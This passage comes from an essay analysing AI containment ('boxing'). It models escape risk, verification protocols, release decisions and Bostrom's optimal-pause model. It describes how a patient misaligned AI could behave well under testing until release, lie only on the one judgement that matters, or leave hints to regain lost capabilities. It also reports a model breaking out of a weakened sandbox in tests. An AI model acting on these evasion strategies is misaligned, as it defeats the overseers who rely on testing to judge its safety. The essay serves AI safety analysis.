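The protocol depends heavily on the assumption that liars who cannot communicate will disagree. But a verdict has only two options, compared with the students' four tyres, and systems that want to get out could each decide independently to approve everything. They would then always agree, and if they outnumbered the honest systems, the protocol would accept their verdicts as true. A more careful liar could judge honestly 499 times and lie only about the proof that mattered. It would agree with the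 honest systems almost as often as they agree with one another.

Negozio acknowledges other limits. He doesn't explain how to build superintelligences that differ enough, or how to box them physically, and running many of them would take a lot of computing power. More boxes also mean more chances of an escape. If each of ten boxes had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be nearly 10%. If no system can make itself fully aligned, the protocol runs forever without releasing any.

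It also avoids the usefulness dilemma only by postponing it. People get nothing from the systems until one is free.

### Deciding on release

Armstrong points out that people with very different values could agree that an oracle is safe if it stays in its box and answers accurately. A free AI acts on its own goals, so its makers have to know what those goals are before they release it. Good behavior in the box is weak evidence of good goals, because a system with bad goals also has a strong reason to behave well until it is out.

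Suppose the makers begin with a 50% chance that the system is good, a 40% chance that it is bad and careless, and a 10% chance that it is bad and patient. A careless system has a 10% chance of failing each test, while good and patient systems never fail. After 20 passed tests, the chance that the system is good is 77%. After 100 it is 83%, and more tests can't raise it further. Nearly all of the remaining 17% is the chance that the system is bad and patient. If releasing a bad system did 1,000 times as much harm as releasing a good one did good, the makers would need the chance that the system is bad to be below about 0.1%.

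More tests of the same kind are a poor use of time, because a good system and a bad one waiting for release could both pass them. The makers need evidence that distinguishes the two.

If the makers started recording the system's history early enough, they could search it for the moment when the system began to hide its intentions. Finding that moment would prove that the system had hidden them. Finding nothing would be only as reliable as the search tools, so the makers would first have to show that the tools can find hidden intentions in systems where somebody had planted them.

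The makers could also stage a release by running the frozen copy in a simulation of the outside world and letting it believe that it is free. A patient system that suspected a trick would keep behaving well. It might also behave well after a real release, but only until it was sure that the release was real.

Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, proposes a kind of proof that lets a weak checker test the claims of a much more capable system. Suppose a colour-blind person wants to know whether two balls differ in colour. They hide the balls, either swap them or don't, then show them again and ask a friend with normal colour vision whether they were swapped. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million tries. A long run of correct answers is therefore strong evidence that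 the balls differ, even though the checker can't see the colours. But the method needs an exact statement to test, and nobody has yet written one that means "this system is safe to release".

With present methods, the makers could probably justify keeping the system and asking it a limited range of questions, but not releasing it. They should write down what would change their minds before they first talk to it, and the people who decide shouldn't be the ones who talk to it. These precautions don't remove the pressure Feynman described, but they make it harder for someone who has benefited from the system's answers to lower the standard for release.

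Yampolskiy goes further and thinks people should never release such an AI, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers wasn't sure he agreed. He expected somebody would eventually build an AI outside any box, and thought it better for the first unboxed one to be benign. That is a fair reason to keep looking for evidence that a boxed AI is benign, but it doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence, since releasing a dangerous AI by mistake would bring about the outcome he wanted to prevent.

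Chalmers suggested removing the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later access to the physical world and to the system's own code. Stages help against a careless system, which may reveal that it is dangerous while the makers can still stop it, but a patient one would wait for the last stage. Access to its code should come last because once the system can rewrite itself, the makers' evidence about it may soon no longer apply. If the makers changed its goals themselves, they would also have to study the new version from the start.

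Destroying the system would end the risk from that copy and any chance of learning more from it. Chalmers thought switching off a whole simulated world might amount to genocide if the systems in it were conscious, and suggested slowing their clocks instead. An easier option for the plan's makers is to stop the system and keep the file until they have better tools.

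## How long the box would hold, and how long it needs to

The box has to hold until people have finished studying the system inside it. Nobody has measured how long a box would hold or how long the study would take, because nobody has yet had such a system. But several writers have argued about the first, and a 2026 model by Nick Bostrom gives a rough idea of how long the system's makers might want for the second.

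### Speed, intelligence and number of uses

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that a box would fail against a mind no cleverer than a person if that mind were fast enough. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that would also happen to set them free.

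The faster an AI thinks, the less time a box can be expected to hold it. Suppose a prisoner who thinks at ordinary speed has a 1% chance per century of finding a way out. The chance of escape would reach 50% after about 69 centuries, which a mind a million times faster would live through in about two and a half days.

But running faster gives the system more time to think without giving it more information. If a gatekeeper replies once a minute, the system has almost two years to plan each message, yet it learns no more from the reply than a slow system would. Vinge suggested that speed alone has limits, since a dog's mind might run very fast for a thousand years without reaching one human insight. The makers also choose the hardware, so they can run the system slowly if they accept that studying it will take longer.

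Yudkowsky's verdict depends on the AI's intelligence instead. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he calls total loss probable if an unFriendly transhuman AI is in a basement and definite if it is loose on the internet, so he leaves a small chance of avoiding it in the basement. He doesn't defend this verdict there but asks readers to accept it for the moment. Early in the book, he writes that safeguards which rely on an AI's limited intelligence or false beliefs might work very well in the short term but would fail utterly in the long term. The plan only has to work in the short term, but he doesn't say how long that is.

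Alexey Turchin, who studies threats to human survival, is more hopeful about weaker systems. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) lists more than 50 safety measures in four levels, like the defences of a nuclear power plant. The levels are safe design, monitoring that stops the AI when it turns against its owners, isolation, and last-resort measures outside the box. He thinks together they could have a fairly high chance of containing a roughly human-level AI, but not a superintelligence. He also thinks any confinement fails eventually, so people should use a general AI only a limited number of times.

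Turchin measures the box's lifetime in uses instead of months. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error, people can use the AI 1,000 times with a 90% chance of avoiding such an error. Over 10,000 uses, that chance falls to 37%. A thousand uses is not many for a research programme. If the makers checked 1,000 of the system's answers at random, as they might to measure its honesty, they would use up all 1,000.

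He suggests making requests that reduce the need for further uses. For example, people could ask the AI once for a narrow program that searches for life-extending drugs, then rely on that program. This saves uses, but it also lets something the AI made leave the box. If the program were harmful, the box would have failed on the first request.

Turchin thinks an AI's intelligence matters even more than the number of times people use it. He expects that people could run an AI with an IQ of 100 a billion times without any risk of it taking over the world, but that one with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once. He estimates that an AI would be useful and still controllable at roughly the ability of ten people working together, and thinks one equal to more than a thousand people would break most of the defences. He calls the figure of ten an intuitive bet, and the other figures don't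 seem much better supported.

### From monthly risk to holding time

These verdicts are easier to compare as claims about risk over time. Let h be the chance per month that the system, or something harmful it made, gets out, given that the box has held so far. The chance that the box is still holding after T months is

S(T) = exp(−total of h over T months)

The box is as likely to have failed as to have held when the total reaches about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If h stays at 1% a month, that takes about 69 months, or nearly six years.

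Now suppose the system keeps improving in the box, so that h starts at 1% but doubles every month. The total after T months is then

0.01 × (2^T − 1) / ln 2

This reaches 0.69 after about 5.6 months, when the risk has risen to 49% a month. The same box, starting with the same system, holds about twelve times as long if the system has stopped improving.

A stronger box helps much less if they leave self-improvement on. The table gives the time to even odds for boxes of different strength.

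| Escape risk in the first month | Risk stays the same | Risk doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 months | 2.5 months |
| 1% | 69 months | 5.6 months |
| 0.1% | 58 years | 8.9 months |
| 0.01% | 578 years | 12.2 months |

Each tenfold increase in the box's strength multiplies the time it can hold a frozen system by ten, but adds only about three months for a self-improving one. Stopping self-improvement should therefore come before most other work on the box.

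The doubling time matters too. If the risk doubled every 3.6 months, as METR found AI time horizons did, a box that started at 1% would reach even odds of failing after about 14 months. That would take 54 days if the risk doubled weekly and 10.5 days if it doubled daily. The weekly and daily figures are the relevant ones for a hard takeoff.

A 50% chance of escape is also far too high for something that might kill everyone. If the makers will accept no more than a 1% chance of escape in total, a frozen system with a risk of 1% a month can run for one month. A system whose risk starts at 1% a month and doubles monthly can run for about 23 days.

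The risk from a frozen system might change over time. Turchin warns that a confined AI could become much more capable without new code or hardware, for example by finding a better rule for how to work. Restarting the AI from its saved state would erase such a discovery, unless the AI had left a hint in its answers that the makers later fed back to it. People may also become careless or, as Carl Feynman expected, more eager to let the system out as it proves useful. The risk could also fall, because the makers can find and repair weak points.

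An escape may be hard to recognize. Turchin borrows an example from the writer Stanisław Lem in which an AI solves the world's ecological problems by changing the composition of toothpaste, having calculated that this will lower human fertility. Such a system could stay in its box the whole time, and for years after the box had failed, the makers would think it was still holding.

### Barriers that fail together

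Turchin estimates the combined strength of about 30 measures by assuming that each one fails 90% of the time. If they fail independently, all 30 would fail together about 4.2% of the time (0.9³⁰), so at least one would stop the system about 96% of the time. He gives isolation alone only about a 10% chance of stopping a hostile AI, and adds that people who need it have most likely failed already.

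Turchin knows that multiplying the failure rates may be wrong, because a sufficiently capable system may get past every barrier. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system can do this, and that otherwise each measure fails 80% of the time, independently of the rest. Any single measure still fails 90% of the time, as in his example, but all 30 now fail together 50.1% of the time instead of 4.2%. Adding another 30 measures would barely change the result.

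Nuclear accidents also show how safety layers can fail together, although Turchin mostly cites the industry as a success. At Chernobyl, the tips of the emergency control rods briefly increased the reaction that the rods were meant to stop, and the emergency generators were off. The accident happened while the staff were simulating a different accident. Safety measures, including tests, can therefore contribute to an accident, and a team that tests its box by provoking the system inside takes a similar risk.

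The value of a second barrier also depends on how quickly the makers notice a breach. Suppose each of two barriers has a 10% chance of failing in any month. If the makers inspect and repair both at the end of every month, the system has to break both in the same month. The chance of that is 1% each month, so the chance of escape reaches 50% after 69 months. If nobody notices that the inner barrier has failed, the system can work on the outer one for as long as it needs, and the chance of escape reaches 50% after about 17 months. This is a good reason to put an alarm on the inner barrier, even if it means a slightly weaker outer one.

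Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, arrange such failures in a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show which failures must combine to cause an accident. In their tree, a catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold at once: a takeoff can produce a superintelligence, people build a seed AI, containment fails, people fail to make the system's goals safe, the system does not make them safe by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on them. They give no probabilities because many of the values are highly uncertain.

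The paper divides containment into limits on the takeoff and containment of the resulting superintelligence. In one sentence, containment fails if either of these fails, but in the next it fails only if both do. If the limits have a 20% chance of failing and containment of the superintelligence has an independent 50% chance, the overall chance of failure is 60% under the first version and 10% under the second. The second must be the intended one, since an AI that never takes off can't become a superintelligence that gets out.

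In this plan, freezing the system limits takeoff and the box contains it. The 10% figure is too optimistic here because either failure makes the other more likely. If the freeze fails, the box has to hold a much more capable system. If the box fails, the frozen copy may reach computers where it can start improving again. The freeze still helps a great deal, mainly by keeping the box's own risk low, but the makers shouldn't count it as a second, independent barrier.

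### What a box's record can show

No general method can prove in advance that an arbitrary system is harmless, so the makers would have to estimate the escape risk from evidence. The simplest evidence is that the box has held so far, but this is weak. Turchin points out that the space shuttle worked the first time and was lost on its 25th flight. After 24 successful flights, an engineer who knew nothing else could have been 95% confident only that the risk per flight was below about 12%. Likewise, if a box had held for 24 months and its makers knew nothing else, they could be 95% confident only that the risk of escape per month was below about 12%.

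The makers can estimate the risk of escape a little better if they have only a few possibilities in mind. Suppose they think the box is equally likely to be weak, with a continuous escape rate of 10% a month, or strong, with a rate of 0.1%. If it holds for a year, the chance that it is weak falls from 50% to 23%. After two years it is 8.5%. This reasoning assumes that they would notice an escape and that the system tries equally hard every month. A patient system might make no attempt for two years, and the makers would become confident in an untested box.

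Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

The 3.1% figure can't serve as the monthly risk in the formula, because a scenario isn't a month and the sandbox was deliberately weak. A strong box should do better. The test also mainly shows whether a model will leave when leaving is easy. A superintelligence in a strong box might look for flaws that no tester knows about, and it might behave well in any test it recognised. The large difference between the two models is more informative, because it suggests that the escape risk depends heavily on what the system is inclined to do, which the makers may be able to change, as well as on how strong the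 box is.

### Bostrom's pause

How long the makers need depends on what they are waiting for. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch a superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%. At 97%, their life expectancy would be 3% of 1,400 years, or 42 years, which is slightly more than the 40 they would have without a launch.

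People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk, but about 2.5% of them die each year. Suppose a launch today has a 20% risk of catastrophe, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. During the first year, the risk falls by two percentage points. But 80% of those who die that year would have survived a launch, so about 2% of the population lose the chance to live much longer. The benefit of waiting is only slightly larger than the harm, and the best delay under these assumptions is about eight months.

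A later version, closer to the plan, divides the time before launch into a first phase, in which nobody has artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a second, in which people have it but hold it back. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up at the start of the second phase, which he calls the "safety windfall". Researchers can then run the actual system in constrained environments, look for ways it fails, and get its help with their work. The plan stops a takeoff in the middle for a similar reason, although its system may be less capable, so its makers may learn less from it about a superintelligence.

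In his main example, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year from then on. People in this example also value later years less, consider life after a successful launch twice as good, and are somewhat averse to risk. The table gives the best pause in three of the eight settings in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column uses these research rates to calculate the risk left at launch in the setting where AGI is available now.

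| Risk of catastrophe if launched today | Best pause if AGI is available now | If it arrives in 5 years | If it arrives in 20 years | Risk left at launch if it is available now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | None | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 9.4 months | None | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 3.6 months | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 3.6 months | 32% |
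| 99% | 6.3 years | 5.7 years | 3.6 months | 40% |

The pauses are shorter when AGI arrives later, because research has already reduced the risk by then. Research reduces it by 5% a year in the five-year setting and by 10% a year in the 20-year setting.

The same few pause lengths recur because they are the points at which research slows down. The fastest period ends after 0.3 years (3.6 months), the next after 1.3 years and the third after 6.3 years. Bostrom chose these periods as illustrations and did not measure them. If the fast period lasted two years, many of the best pauses would be about two years long. The model gives a good reason to wait while research is progressing quickly, but the makers can't use it to work out how long that will be.

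The risk left at launch is more troubling. In the model, someone who faces a 20% risk pauses for 1.3 years and then launches with a risk of about 10%, because waiting longer would do living people more harm than good. At Bostrom's rates of progress, cutting the risk from 20% to 1% would take about 110 years.

The best length for a pause also depends on other assumptions. If AGI is available now and carries a 50% risk, the best pause in the main version is 1.3 years. It would be 14.9 years if medicine had already reduced ordinary death rates to those of healthy young people and people cared more about the distant future. If ordinary death rates doubled instead, it would still be 1.3 years.

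Bostrom also lets the launch decision depend on safety tests. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time, so the tests can identify very risky systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. When AGI is available now and nobody knows how risky it is, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If research stays fast for longer, testing shortens the pause and slightly raises the risk, because people launch sooner when a system keeps passing. In both cases, people are better off deciding based on test results than fixing a launch date in advance.

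In the simplest version of the model, if research makes no progress at all, the best choice is to launch at once, even at a risk of 95%. A team that used the model to run a box would therefore have a reason to release its system if it had learned nothing from it. That may follow if only living people's life expectancy counts, but it is a terrible rule for deciding when to release a boxed AI.

### How a pause can go wrong

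Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach AGI quickly, then be ready to slow down before they deploy it fully. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could do harm.

People who pause too early may be unwilling to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less careful developers, or to the military if the rules exempt it. A pause may also create an overhang of better chips and algorithms. Governments may build an oppressive system of control to enforce the pause, or never end it.

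Bostrom thinks these dangers are smaller when the leading developer pauses only for as long as its lead lasts, because nobody has to create a new authority and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. The plan's halt is most like this kind of pause. But he says it is unclear who leads, and that any lead is only a few months. That might be long enough for a pause of 3.6 months, but not one of 1.3 years. A pause of six weeks, the length of Anthropic's 2026 training delay, would reduce a 20% risk to about 17% at the fastest rate of progress he considers.

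### Who the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence, objects to the whole approach because it counts only people alive today. Much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom states this limit openly, but Häggström thinks it lets him publish reckless conclusions and then disown them. Häggström doesn't dispute the pause lengths.

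He also argues that the model measures people's well-being and ignores most of what they want. He thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He dreads the prospect of policymakers using the paper.

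Readers on LessWrong made similar points in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. Another replied that most people do care mainly about those now alive, as falling birth rates and ordinary politics suggest. Bostrom answered that he doesn't think this moral view is correct overall, but that it may be part of a more plausible one and is worth working out separately.

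That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but the best length for a pause depends heavily on whom we count. Suppose only humanity's survival matters, and the only danger in waiting is a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI wipes everyone out. With Bostrom's rates of progress and a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is then about 33 years instead of 1.3. Bostrom noted in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified on this view if they made extinction less likely.

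### Comparing the two times

Bostrom's model leaves out the chance that the system escapes while researchers study it in constrained environments. The escape formula can supply that chance. The table gives the chance that a box holds through each of his three most common pauses.

| Pause | Risk stays at 0.1% a month | Risk stays at 1% a month | Risk starts at 1% and doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
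| 3.6 months | 99.6% | 96% | 85% |
| 1.3 years | 98% | 86% | Almost none |
| 6.3 years | 93% | 47% | Almost none |

If the system keeps improving, the makers are very unlikely to complete even the 1.3-year pause. If the system is frozen, completing it seems possible, provided the box is good. To have a 99% chance of holding for 1.3 years, the box needs an escape risk below about 1 in 1,550 a month. For 6.3 years, the risk has to be below about 1 in 7,500 a month. The makers couldn't confirm either figure by watching, since they would need almost 390 years without an escape to be 95% sure that the monthly risk was below 1 in 1,550. They would have to rely on the design of the box and on what they knew about the system.

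Whether a leaky box is better than none depends on what the makers would do otherwise. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system is harmful, that only a harmful system would escape, and that an escape is exactly as bad as a release. If the makers release the system at once, the risk is 20%. If they study it in a perfect box for 1.3 years and then release it, the risk falls to 10.5% at Bostrom's rates of progress. If the box has an escape risk of 1% a month, the total risk is 10.9%, and even at 10% a month it is only 13.4%. Leaks add so little risk here because an escape is only an early release of a system that the makers might have released anyway.

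But the makers could also leave the system switched off. Compared with that, escapes over the 1.3 years add about two percentage points to the risk of disaster in the box that leaks at 1% a month, and about 11 in the one that leaks at 10%. So a team that is determined to release its system should welcome almost any box. If the team is willing to keep the file in storage instead, it should run the system only in a very good box.

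The escape risk builds up mainly while the system is running, but research can continue when it is off, so running the system less makes the box more likely to hold for long enough. If the risk is a constant 1% per month of running time, a box has about a 2% chance of holding through the 33-year pause with the system running throughout. If the system runs for only one day a month, it runs for about 13 months in total, and the box has an 88% chance of holding.

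Keeping the system off most of the time best suits the later years of such a pause, when Bostrom expects progress to come from slow, basic research, and least suits the first months, when the makers would learn most by running it. It does not slow rivals or stop thieves, so the makers would still have to guard the file for all 33 years.
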